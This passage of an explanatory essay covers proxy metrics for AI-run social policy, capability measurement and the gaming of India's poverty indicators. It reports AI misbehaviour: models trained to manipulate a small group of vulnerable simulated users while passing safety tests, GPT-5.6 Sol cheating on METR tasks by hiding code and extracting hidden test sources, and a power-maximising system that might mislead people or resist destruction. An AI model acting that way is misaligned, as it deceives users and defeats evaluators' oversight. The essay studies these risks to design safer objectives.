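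In one version, only 2 per cent of users rewarded this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the harm. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration either. Adding safety data to training had little effect on the behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

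The users were simulated, and the researchers generated backgrounds for the vulnerable ones that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real residents would be harder to sort by vulnerability, but a district system with clinic and benefit records would have far more information about them than one conversation provides.

More recent systems are also much better at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters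 moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, it raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

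The researchers instructed these systems to persuade and measured opinions right after the conversation. Their results therefore don't show that a system scored on welfare indicators would start persuading residents on its own, or that any change in opinion would last until the next survey. But together with the training experiments, the results make the possibility hard to dismiss. A ministry would have to hire thousands of canvassers to influence its own survey, and one of them would probably reveal it, whereas a system that already writes to every resident about appointments could do it at almost no extra cost.

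### How METR scored cheating

Evidence that strong systems exploit their tests comes mostly from software. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published results in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*).

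METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

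| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

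These results show that a capable system may look for a way around a task without being asked, which can make a carefully designed score nearly impossible to interpret. But they can't show how often a system would do the same in a district. A program can try an exploit and learn the result within seconds, whereas a welfare policy may take years to change an indicator, and the people it affects can object.

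The district is also harder to protect because METR could compare the model's behaviour with the rules of each task and call some of it cheating, but social policy has no such rules for most of what could go wrong. An evaluator who looked only for cheating would not object to using legal fines to raise turnout.

### Searching less hard

One reply is to accept these dangers and limit the optimization. In the example with rare large faults, the system looked for the best score among a million programmes. It could instead set a threshold and pick at random among the programmes that reach it. Kwa and colleagues mention this as a possible model of a satisficing agent, one that takes any acceptable action rather than the best one.

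| Threshold | Average real gain |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 15 |
| 20 points | 23 |
| 30 points | 19 |
| 40 points | 1 |
| Highest score only | About 0 |

Up to a point, a higher threshold finds better programmes. Beyond that point, accurately recorded programmes become scarce while the thousand faulty ones remain, so the system mostly picks faulty ones. A threshold of 20 points keeps most of the benefit of searching and nearly all the protection. But the best threshold depends on how common the faults are, and operators who knew that could probably correct the records instead.

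Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting side effects. If the system had to leave participation and free time exactly as they were, it would stop at the second row of the district's table, and every gain in the score would be a real gain. But someone must know which attributes to protect, and the designer couldn't list them all. They also suggest updating the objective frequently, which works in their model only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

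### Penalties for unfamiliar policies

A penalty for departing from known policies doesn't require a full list of what people value. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract such a penalty from the proxy:

objective = proxy score − λ√χ²

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the situations and actions the system brings about differ from those under the base policy. The weight λ is zero if the proxy correlates perfectly with the true goal, and it rises as the correlation weakens. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy's gain, suitably scaled, is larger than the penalty, the true goal must also have improved.

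They tested this in several simulations. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. For the chatbot, the true goal was the score from a larger, more reliable reward model. Higher numbers are better, and each row has its own scale.

| | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True goal |
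|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented the damage in all four cases. It also achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true goal in traffic and diabetes, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation. These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best, which a district that can't measure its true goal would have no sure way of finding.

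The kind of penalty matters too. Chatbot developers usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far a system departs from its base policy. If a system always does something that its base policy does once in 1,000 cases, the KL penalty is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9, while χ² is 999. If the base policy does it once in a million cases, the KL penalty only doubles to 13.8, but χ² rises to 999,999. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have heavy tails, a system can achieve an enormous score with almost no KL penalty and no real improvement.

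A penalty can also fail if it applies only to individual actions. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time kept its actions close to the base policy's, yet patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a system could cut each clinic's opening hours by a few minutes a month without ever making an unusual decision. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize unusual situations as well as unusual actions.

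All these penalties protect residents, but they also protect the status quo. If girls in the district have never gone to secondary school, a programme that enrols them is a large departure from known policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover a policy that leads to situations the base policy never reaches. Officials could widen the base policy with small trials of new programmes, which would also let them check whether the indicator still matched people's real options.

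*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition but corrects the proxy itself. It gives a proof that, under its assumptions, optimizing the repaired proxy does not leave people worse off than the reference policy did. Repairing the proxy would be less conservative than adding a penalty, as long as the people giving feedback can judge the true goal and the system can't influence them.

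### What manipulation costs

Goodhart, the economist the law is named after, has also questioned whether the damage is inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a model trained on honest data. People later manipulate the data it receives because its predictions affect them. Hennessy and Goodhart find that the size of the resulting error depends on the cost of manipulation.

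A simple case shows why. Suppose a school gains *b* for each point by which it inflates an indicator, where *b* is the indicator's weight in the score. Inflating it by *m* points costs the school (k/2) × m², so each further point is harder to fake. The school stops when the next point costs as much as it brings in, which happens at m = b/k. The false part of its score is then

b × m = b²/k

Halving the weight therefore cuts the inflation to a quarter. If the district replaced one indicator with four that are equally hard to inflate, each with a quarter of the weight, total inflation would also fall to a quarter. This is a better reason to add indicators than the one from the omitted-attributes model, because it applies even if some attributes remain uncounted.

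Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, suits this case because it penalizes the sum of squared weights. But Hennessy and Goodhart find that standard penalties are inappropriate when the cost of manipulation depends on the percentage by which a figure is changed. For example, a school with 1,000 pupils may be able to invent 50 as easily as a school with 100 pupils can invent 5. They show that manipulation-proof prediction is still possible if the designer knows the costs. The designer tests each set of weights on the data as they would look after everyone had responded to those weights, and chooses the set that predicts best.

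AI can lower *k* by making manipulation easier. If *k* falls to a tenth of its previous value, inflation at the same weights rises tenfold, and a designer who still relies on the old value will choose the wrong weights. In 2017, one student was already using a computer program to produce fake public comments with almost no effort. The formula also assumes that whoever inflates the score bears the burden of doing so. A school spends staff time and risks its reputation, but an autonomous agent that inflates its own score risks nothing unless its operators have built a penalty into its objective.

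## The case for measuring people's options directly

Penalties and careful weighting make an indicator harder to inflate, but they don't change what it measures. If the district's indicator of participation is turnout, a fine for staying at home will still raise it. Some capability theorists think it is a mistake for an institution to count functionings at all, and would rather measure what people could do. The fine wouldn't raise the system's score on such a measure, since it adds votes by taking away the option of not voting.

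*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) makes a related case against measuring resources. Lundgard argues that researchers who judge an algorithm's fairness by how it distributes resources repeat a mistake that capability theorists found in the philosopher John Rawls's work, which is to ignore conversion factors such as disability. He also asks whether the public can understand and verify a measure. Verification is the main difficulty for direct measures of options.

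Options are hard to measure directly because the ones people don't take are counterfactual. If a resident stayed at home on election day, the electoral roll looks the same whether or not she could have voted. Researchers can compare her with similar residents who did vote, but those residents may differ in some way nobody recorded, such as having a sister who minds the children.

### Asking people what they could do

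The obvious way to learn what options people have is to ask them. In *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009), Paul Anand and colleagues surveyed about a thousand British adults with a questionnaire based on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, which runs from bodily health to play and control over one's environment. Respondents said, for instance, whether health limited their daily activities more than it did for others their age, whether anything prevented them from moving home, and how safe they felt walking alone near home.

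Answers to questions about many areas of life correlated with life satisfaction, even after the researchers controlled for personality. They did this because a cheerful person may answer every question positively. But the correlation is odd evidence for a capability measure, since a question that tracks satisfaction closely may be picking up the contentment that capability theorists wanted to avoid measuring.

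Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published the much shorter ICECAP-A in 2012 for economic evaluations of health care. It has five questions, on how far a person can feel settled and secure, have love and friendship, be independent, achieve and progress, and have enjoyment. Each question has four possible answers, which makes 1,024 combinations. Values from a separate survey of the British public are used to convert each combination into a score between 0 and 1.

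In validation studies, people in worse health or poorer circumstances generally had lower scores, as the designers expected, which shows that the answers aren't arbitrary. But health is a functioning and income is a resource, so agreement with them can't show that the questionnaire detects options people have but haven't taken. When a woman with a loving family reports that she can have a lot of love and support, she may be describing the family she already has.

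People's answers about their freedom can adapt to their circumstances, just as their desires do. Someone who has never thought of leaving her village may say that nothing stops her. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary people. If a respondent says an imaginary woman is perfectly free to travel although she needs her husband's permission, researchers can discount what the respondent says about her own freedom. This makes the interview longer, and it works only if respondents judge themselves by the standard they apply to others. A system that talks to residents every day could influence how they rate both themselves and the imaginary people.

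### Sending someone to ask

Field tests measure access without relying on respondents' judgment. Researchers send matched applicants who differ in one characteristic to ask for the same thing, and record who gets it. The method comes from research on discrimination in housing and jobs, but it suits capabilities well because it can show that an option exists even if no resident has used it.

For *Auditing Access to Specialty Care for Children with Public Insurance* (2011), Joanna Bisgaier and Karin Rhodes had callers pose as mothers and ring 273 specialist clinics in and around Chicago. Each clinic got two calls about a month apart, in which the caller reported the same symptoms but different insurance. Clinics refused an appointment to 66 per cent of callers with public insurance and 11 per cent of those with private insurance. Where a clinic accepted both, the publicly insured child waited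 22 days longer on average. An indicator of insurance coverage like Colombia's would have counted the two children as equal.

The same method works for public offices. Corrado Giulietti, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, emailed simple questions to about 19,000 American libraries, school districts, sheriffs and other local offices. About 72 per cent replied to senders with distinctively white names and 68 per cent to senders with distinctively Black names. In the district, testers could ask election officials how to register to vote, or ask a school for a place for a fifteen-year-old girl.

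These tests give the best evidence of any method here, but only about options that somebody grants on request. A tester cannot find out whether a resident could leave her husband, or change religion without losing her friends. The tests also measure only the clinic. The caller has a telephone, speaks the language and never has to make the journey, so the result omits the conversion factors that stop real residents. Every call also takes up time that a receptionist could have spent helping a patient.

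### A theorem about counting

Suppose that surveys and field tests had somehow produced a full list of each resident's options. The system would still need a way to compare the lists. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a ranking that satisfies three conditions:

- Two people who have only one option each are equally free, whatever the options are.
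- Two different options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two lists doesn't change which of them gives more freedom, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only consistent way to rank sets of options that meets all of these conditions is to count the options, even though each condition sounds harmless. A ranking is consistent if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

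Suppose one resident can get to town by train or bus and another by bicycle or car. The first condition makes having only the train equal to having only the car. Adding the bus to both makes train and bus equal to car and bus. The first condition also makes having only the bus equal to having only the bicycle, and adding the car to both makes car and bus equal to bicycle and car. So train and bus are equal to bicycle and car. Repeating the step makes all lists of the same length equal, and the second condition ranks longer lists above shorter ones.

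Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend counting options, and they gave an example of its flaw. One person has only a train, another has only a red car, and each is then given a blue car. By counting, the two are still equally free, though one can now choose between rail and road and the other only between colours. The problem lies in the third condition, because what an option adds depends on what a person already has. As Sen had warned, counting also ignores quality, so a choice among three terrible lives is worth as much as a choice among three wonderful ones.

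### Empowerment in bits

Computer scientists have a measure that deals with some duplicates automatically. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 and called it empowerment. It is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is her action and S is the later state. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows what she did. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which she might choose each action, so the result doesn't depend on what she usually does. If she can bring about *k* different states with certainty, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of *k*.

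Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate it with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person to get through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. If she can also stay where she is, the sums are as follows:

| Open doors | Places she can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 bits |
| B | 2 | 1 bit |
| B and C | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| All four | 3 | 1.58 bits |

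The measure also discounts unreliable options. Suppose a resident can set out for the clinic or stay at home. If the bus always comes, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If it comes only half the time, the mix of choices that maximizes the measure is to set out on 40 per cent of days, so that she arrives on 20 per cent. The uncertainty about where she ends up is 0.72 bits, of which 0.40 remain once we know whether she set out. Her empowerment is the difference, 0.32 bits. A simple count would give her two options in both cases.

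### Assistants that widen choices

The attraction for AI is that an assistant could help people without guessing what they want. Du and colleagues first tried this in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. Some assistants tried to infer the person's goal from the person's movements and clear a path to it. Others only raised the person's empowerment. With the person in the centre of the grid:

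| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Chose between two goals, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Raised empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Assistants that guessed the wrong goal sometimes pushed a block onto the real one, and the person then waited beside it until time ran out. The assistant that maximized empowerment was slower but never failed this way.

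Du and colleagues then had 20 people play a video game in which they land a spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot that can't see the landing site. The players succeeded in 17 per cent of landings with an ordinary copilot and in 33 per cent when the copilot's reward included a small bonus for empowerment. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the players and hovered. This kept the players' options open, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, but it also stopped them from landing.

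The bonus in this study was the spread of the positions the craft reached in ten random simulations, a stand-in for empowerment, which is too slow to compute while somebody is playing. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found that this stand-in fails in harder tasks. In a cooking game set in a cramped kitchen, an assistant that used it scored 5 points, against 69 for one that moved at random. Their own method, which learns to predict the states that a person's actions lead to, scored 91. The cook being assisted was a program trained to imitate human players, not a real person.

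Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, more empowerment raises the minimum average reward people are guaranteed. The proof assumes that every state of the world is equally likely to be what someone wants, and that people can eventually reach any state. Neither assumption fits a district where most residents want similar things and many can't get them.

Their version of empowerment measures the influence of the actions people actually take, without searching for the mix of actions that would have the most influence. This should worry capability theorists, because an action that somebody never takes contributes nothing. The man who fasts for religious reasons would get no credit for being able to eat. Estimating empowerment from behaviour makes it practical, but also turns it back into a measure of functionings.

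*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The method trains an assistant to write only the longest stretch of text that another model can predict well enough, and then to stop. This is a sensible way to keep the assistant from doing too much, since it handles the routine work and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. But a predictable choice can still be an important one. For example, the assistant may write the usual code for storing passwords when the programmer would have chosen a different method.

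Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, base their measure of power on goals instead of information. For every goal a person might have, their system estimates the probability that she would reach it if she tried. It squares these probabilities and adds them up, and the logarithm of the total is her power in bits. Squaring favours reliable options, so two goals she can reach with certainty total 2, or 1 bit, while four goals she has an even chance of reaching total only 1, or 0 bits.

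Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from most of the cells. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. The result is neat, but the grid is far simpler than a district. By their own analysis, a system with this objective might also mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs helped them reach more goals. It would usually stop people from destroying it, since they would lose its help.

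They also warn of "wishful thinking." The system calculates people's power from its own model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the system can count options that don't exist. This can be harder to detect than a clerk inventing pupils, which leaves a false record for an inspector to find. If the system overrates the bus service, there may be no false record, only a prediction about journeys that nobody has attempted.

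### Television channels and marriages

Empowerment doesn't count a second route to the same outcome as an extra option, but only if the model treats the outcomes as the same. If the model of the district recorded the colour of the bus, a red bus and a blue bus would count as two options, as in Pattanaik and Xu's example. The measure also ignores how much a choice matters: a remote control with 1,000 channels gives its owner nearly 10 bits, while deciding whether to marry gives 1. An agent under pressure to increase measured choice could add channels much more cheaply than clinics.

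One reply is that more options can make people worse at choosing. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, account for this by assuming that people make mistakes, and make more of them when the menu is longer. For someone who is moderately good at choosing (a value of 2 for the parameter in their model), the best menu has about six options and is worth 1.1 bits. A menu of 20 is worth 0.65 bits, about the same as a menu of two. This would stop the system from overwhelming residents with choices, but it wouldn't ensure that the six options are worth having.

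Another approach is to group similar options and count the groups, so that a red car and a blue car count as one option. But someone has to decide which options belong together, and a ministry that runs two nearly identical training schemes will want them counted separately.

The most thorough reply is to weight options by their value. If each television channel had a thousandth of the weight of a serious option, all 1,000 together would count as much as one serious option. Pattanaik and Xu took a step in this direction in 1998 by considering the preferences a reasonable person might have. In their approach, an option that no reasonable person would choose adds nothing. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing their plain sum over goals with one that weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the system learns about her.

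If the system learns the weights from behaviour, it will give little weight to things people have stopped hoping for, and will gain little by providing them. If officials or philosophers set the weights, they decide what a good life contains, and their choices need the same public defence that Ravallion demanded for the weights in development indices. Either way, the measure loses its appeal for AI, which was that nobody had to say what people want.

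Weighting doesn't help when a valuable choice closes off others. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer places to go on holiday, and that an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. The same is true of marrying, taking a vow or staying to run the family farm. People use their freedom partly to make commitments that limit it, and a score that always rises with the number of open options counts each of these decisions as a loss.

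### One person's options and another's

Widening one person's choices can also narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests this in simulated grids with an assistant, a user and a bystander. Training rewards the assistant only for helping the user, and the researchers measure the bystander's empowerment afterwards. They conclude that disempowering the bystander is a general consequence of training an assistant in a shared environment. In the district, a booking agent that takes every early appointment for its own users leaves the other residents with the late ones.

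An obvious remedy is to score everyone. Heitzig and Potham do so with a formula that favours people who have little. Leaving out the adjustments for time, it is

score = −(1/X₁^ξ + 1/X₂^ξ + …)

where each X is the effective number of goals that one person can reach and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. Take two people with two options each and set ξ at 1. The score is −1. If the system takes one option from the first person, her term alone is −1, and no number of new options for the second person can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham compare this to a minimal individual right.

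The protection weakens as the population grows. With three people, the score starts at −1.5. If the system takes one option from the first person and raises each of the others from two to five, the score improves to −1.4. To protect one resident's last choice against gains for 1,000 others with two options each, ξ must be about 10. At that value, a person with one option counts 1,024 times as heavily as a person with two, so the system would do almost nothing for the second person while the first still had only one option. No single value of ξ both protects individuals and lets a district carry on its ordinary business.

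### A test for real benefit

The formal model in *Beneficent Intelligence*, by Alex John London and Hoda Heidari, avoids adding people's options together. It starts from the way a person turns resources into functionings:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is her resources, s describes her society, and c describes her characteristics, such as being able to read. The function f represents how she uses those resources, and b is the resulting bundle of functionings. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all bundles she could achieve by choosing different resources and uses. London and Heidari pick out two parts of Q. Her "real freedom," Q\*, contains the bundles that meet a minimum standard for every basic capability. Her best life plans, M, are the bundles that no other available bundle beats, judged by her considered values.

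An AI system that merely enlarges Q may provide only a weak benefit, such as a smart speaker that plays music without the owner having to pick up a phone. A thousand television channels would normally be a weak benefit too. A meaningful benefit requires the system to improve Q\* or M, as when it plans meals for an older woman whose memory is failing and so helps her keep living independently.

London and Heidari also set two conditions that every permissible interaction must meet. It must leave a person at least one bundle in Q\*, and for each of her best life plans it must leave her something at least as good by her own values. The first condition distinguishes the person who fasts from the person who starves. Taking away the fasting person's food would not change how he lives, but it would empty his Q\*, because every remaining bundle would fall below the minimum for nourishment.

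The model does less well with Sen's example of a person who loses three styles of life but keeps the one she had picked. If that style was her favourite and meets the minimum, neither condition rules out the loss, although Sen thought the loss could lower her standard of living. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so London and Heidari could still object on other grounds. They also treat a person's values as fixed, which is a serious limitation if the system can influence those values.

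They don't intend anyone to automate the model at present, and expect both ethical and technical difficulties if someone tried. One difficulty is that the model gives no total to maximize, because values have several dimensions and many pairs of bundles are not comparable. A system could at most use the conditions to rule actions out, and applied to a whole district they would rule out a great many. For example, a new road might bring a market within reach of a thousand households but end the quiet that one writer's best plan depends on. The second condition would forbid the road unless the system could offer her something as good.

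## Did India's falling poverty index reflect wider freedom?

Governments still base most social policy on what households have and do. India's government uses a national MPI for this and reports that 248 million people left multidimensional poverty between 2013–14 and 2022–23. This is a very good result for defenders of capability targets, but a household can have a toilet, a gas connection and a bank account without using any of them.

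### Twelve indicators

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, calculates the index with the Alkire-Foster method and a cutoff of one third. According to NITI Aayog's *Multidimensional Poverty in India since 2005-06* (2024), the index keeps the ten indicators of the global MPI and adds maternal health and bank accounts. Nutrition and the two education indicators have a weight of 1/6 each, child mortality and maternal health 1/12 each, and the seven living-standard indicators 1/21 each.

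The bank-account indicator changes who counts as poor. In the global MPI, a household deprived in all six living-standard indicators and nothing else scores 6/18, which is exactly the cutoff, so it counts as poor. In the national MPI, the same six deprivations add up to 6/21, or 28.6 per cent, so the household is poor only if it also lacks a bank account. Even an unused account would therefore take it out of official poverty. There can't be many such households, because people deprived in all six indicators are usually undernourished or short of schooling too.

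The two extra indicators also did not cause the fall in poverty. Hindustan Times' *A richer measure of poverty* reports that India's global MPI figure fell from 28 per cent in 2015–16 to 16 per cent in 2019–21. The national figure fell from 25 to 15 per cent.

### Three surveys and two estimates

The government's headline compares 29.17 per cent in 2013–14 with 11.28 per cent in 2022–23. Neither figure comes from a survey.

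| Period | Share of people in poverty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 55.34% | Survey |
| 2013–14 | 29.17% | Interpolation |
| 2015–16 | 24.85% | Survey |
| 2019–21 | 14.96% | Survey |
| 2022–23 | 11.28% | Projection |

For 2013–14, NITI Aayog assumed that poverty had fallen by 7.69 per cent every year between the surveys before and after, which is unlikely to be far wrong. For 2022–23, it assumed that the faster decline after 2015–16, 10.66 per cent a year, had continued. This projection accounts for 3.68 percentage points of the official 17.89-point fall, or about a fifth.

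The projected part also covers the pandemic. Interviewers had finished work in 17 states by January 2020, and NITI Aayog concedes that the survey may not fully reflect the effects of Covid. Dipa Sinha, who teaches at Ambedkar University Delhi, wrote in The Wire that the projections have "no basis", although she did not doubt that many of the indicators had improved over twenty years.

### Rankings as reform goals

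The index is a target as well as a statistic. NITI Aayog developed it under the government's Global Indices for Reforms and Growth programme. According to the foreword to NITI Aayog's *National Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2023), the aim is to "improve India's position in globally accepted indices". Ministries and states carry out reforms based on the first edition, and NITI Aayog's chief executive asked district administrations to improve the indicators. The government wants to bring multidimensional poverty below 1 per cent, according to DW's *India's poverty debate* (2024).

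Two researchers argue in Deccan Herald that this attention to rankings favours households whose deprivation is just high enough to count as poor. Helping mainly those households would have raised average deprivation among the people still in poverty, but it fell from 47.1 per cent in 2015–16 to 44.4 per cent in 2019–21. In Bihar, the poorest state, the share of people in poverty fell from 52 to 34 per cent, while average deprivation among the poor fell from 51 to 47 per cent. Some officials may still have picked the easiest cases, but this can't be the main reason poverty fell.

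NITI Aayog's figures also show which deprivations fell most. The last column below shows each indicator's fall multiplied by its weight, as a share of the total for all twelve indicators. The rates include people who aren't counted as poor, so the shares are only a rough guide to how much each indicator contributed to the index's fall.

| Share of people deprived | 2015–16 | 2019–21 | Share of weighted fall |
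|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 37.6% | 31.5% | 21% |
| Sanitation | 51.9% | 30.9% | 20% |
| Cooking fuel | 58.5% | 43.9% | 14% |
| Electricity | 12.2% | 3.3% | 9% |
| Years of schooling | 13.9% | 11.4% | 8% |
| Maternal health | 22.6% | 19.2% | 6% |
| Bank account | 9.7% | 3.7% | 6% |
| The other five | | | 16% |

Sanitation, cooking fuel and bank accounts make up 40 per cent of the improvement. What the index shows therefore depends a good deal on whether people use their toilets, stoves and accounts.

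### Toilets

In October 2014 the government began the Swachh Bharat (Clean India) Mission to end open defecation in the countryside within five years. Officially, the mission had built over 100 million toilets by 2 October 2019, and every village, district and state had declared itself free of open defecation, according to *Rural sanitation* from CEDA, a data centre at Ashoka University.

The National Family Health Survey (NFHS), which supplies the data for the national MPI, was already under way. NDTV reported that the survey found 19 per cent of households still used no toilet, down from 39 per cent in 2015–16. In Bihar, only 62 per cent of households had access to a toilet.

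The official status was wrong mostly because many households had no access to a toilet. The Wire's *Nearly one in five households in India practise open defecation* reports that 83 per cent of the households in the survey had access to one, which leaves 17 per cent without. Since 19 per cent practised open defecation, only about 2 per cent can have had access to a toilet that nobody in the household used. However, the survey question concerns the household as a whole, so the figures would miss a grandfather who still defecates outdoors while his family uses the toilet. The researchers in Deccan Herald point out that caste barriers, poor maintenance or a lack of water can also stop people from using a toilet regularly.

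Private agencies carried out the sanitation ministry's own survey, which produced indicators for releasing funds. It put rural households' access to toilets at 93.3 per cent for 2018–19, while the government's main statistical survey put it at 71.3 per cent for the second half of 2018. Officials rejected the lower figure, suggesting that people hide their toilets in the hope of getting a government grant. The objection is fair, since households can have a stake in their answers too, but it would explain the whole difference only if more than a fifth of rural households had hidden a toilet from the interviewer.

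The declaration didn't affect the national MPI, because NITI Aayog relied on the NFHS. The index still counted 30.9 per cent of people as deprived in sanitation in 2019–21, including those with shared or inadequate toilets. Anyone could compare the false claim with the index.

### Gas connections

The Ujjwala scheme gives poor households a connection for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which replaces wood and dung. NITI Aayog reported in January 2024 that the scheme had distributed 100 million connections and provided clean fuel to 310 million people. The number of connections is not enough to support the second claim, because a family must keep buying refills to cook with gas and may go back to wood when money is short. NITI Aayog's paper does not include the number of refills.

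The poverty index is harder to satisfy, because the survey records what households mainly cook with. In 2019–21 only 58.6 per cent of households used clean fuel, and 43.9 per cent of people counted as deprived on this indicator. Some of the connections came later, so these figures don't show how many had fallen out of use. But the deprivation rate fell by 14.6 percentage points in about four and a half years, so many people did change how they cook.

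When asked about its main cooking fuel, a family that cooks dinner on gas and breakfast over wood may still give the same answer as one that uses only gas. Refill records could help tell them apart, although a low count may only mean that the household is small and needs less gas.

### One rupee in the account

Bank accounts show most clearly that people can have something without using it. In August 2014 the government launched the Jan Dhan scheme to give every household access to banking, and banks opened 296 million accounts in about three years. Many started empty, which critics took as a sign that nobody was using them, so banks came under pressure to reduce the number of empty accounts.

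An Indian Express investigation, partly reproduced in NextBillion's *The One-Rupee Trick* (2016), found that bank staff had made one-rupee deposits in customers' accounts, using their own allowances or money for office maintenance. About 20 branch managers and officials told the reporters, anonymously, that they were under pressure to show fewer zero-balance accounts. Kamlesh, a farmer's wife in Uttar Pradesh, had her passbook updated and found a one-rupee deposit she hadn't made. The reporters used freedom-of-information requests to get data from more than 30 banks and checked passbooks in over 25 villages and cities.

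According to The Wire, 18 public-sector banks and 16 of their regional subsidiaries held 10.5 million Jan Dhan accounts with exactly one rupee in each. This figure doesn't separate staff deposits from customers' own. Even if staff had made every deposit, inflating the indicator would have cost only 10.5 million rupees, or about $160,000 at the time.

These deposits did not lower the poverty index, because a household stops being deprived in this indicator as soon as one member has an account, whatever the balance. By making them, bank staff inflated the share of accounts with money in them, a measure officials had added because the number of accounts did not show whether people used them.

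Members of parliament asked the finance ministry whether it had investigated and how many accounts had received a rupee. In Lok Sabha's *Bank Mitras' and PMJDY* (2017), the ministry replied that it had consulted the banks, and they said they had not instructed their village agents to make such deposits. It did not say how many accounts had received a rupee, and it said it kept no information on how many dormant accounts had become active. This does not contradict the reporters, because staff under pressure can act without instructions. Later in 2017, The Wire, citing the Indian Express, reported that Bank of Baroda and Bank of India had confirmed deposits by their officials.

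One-rupee deposits explain only a small part of the official improvement. One study found that the share of empty accounts fell from 67 to 23 per cent between 2015 and 2016. The 10.5 million one-rupee accounts were at most 6 per cent of all Jan Dhan accounts, so most of the fall must have another cause. The same study found that about 30 per cent of the accounts remained unused, while the rest took nearly two years to become as active as ordinary savings accounts.

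Many accounts were also duplicates. Manuela Günther of the Overseas Development Institute found that 79 per cent of households with a Jan Dhan account also had another kind of account. A duplicate can't improve the poverty index, because the household already counts as having an account, but it can make the scheme look more successful than it is.

### Accounts that women use

The NFHS measures use better because interviewers ask women whether they have an account that they themselves use. Hindustan Times' *Health cover, welfare drive India’s social gains* gives most of the results, and People's Archive of Rural India's *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-5) 2019-21* gives the figure for 2019–21. The table shows the share of women who did not have such an account.

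| | No account in the household | Women with no account they use |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 2015–16 | 9.7% | 47% |
| 2019–21 | 3.7% | 21.4% |
| 2023–24 | 1.8% | 11% |

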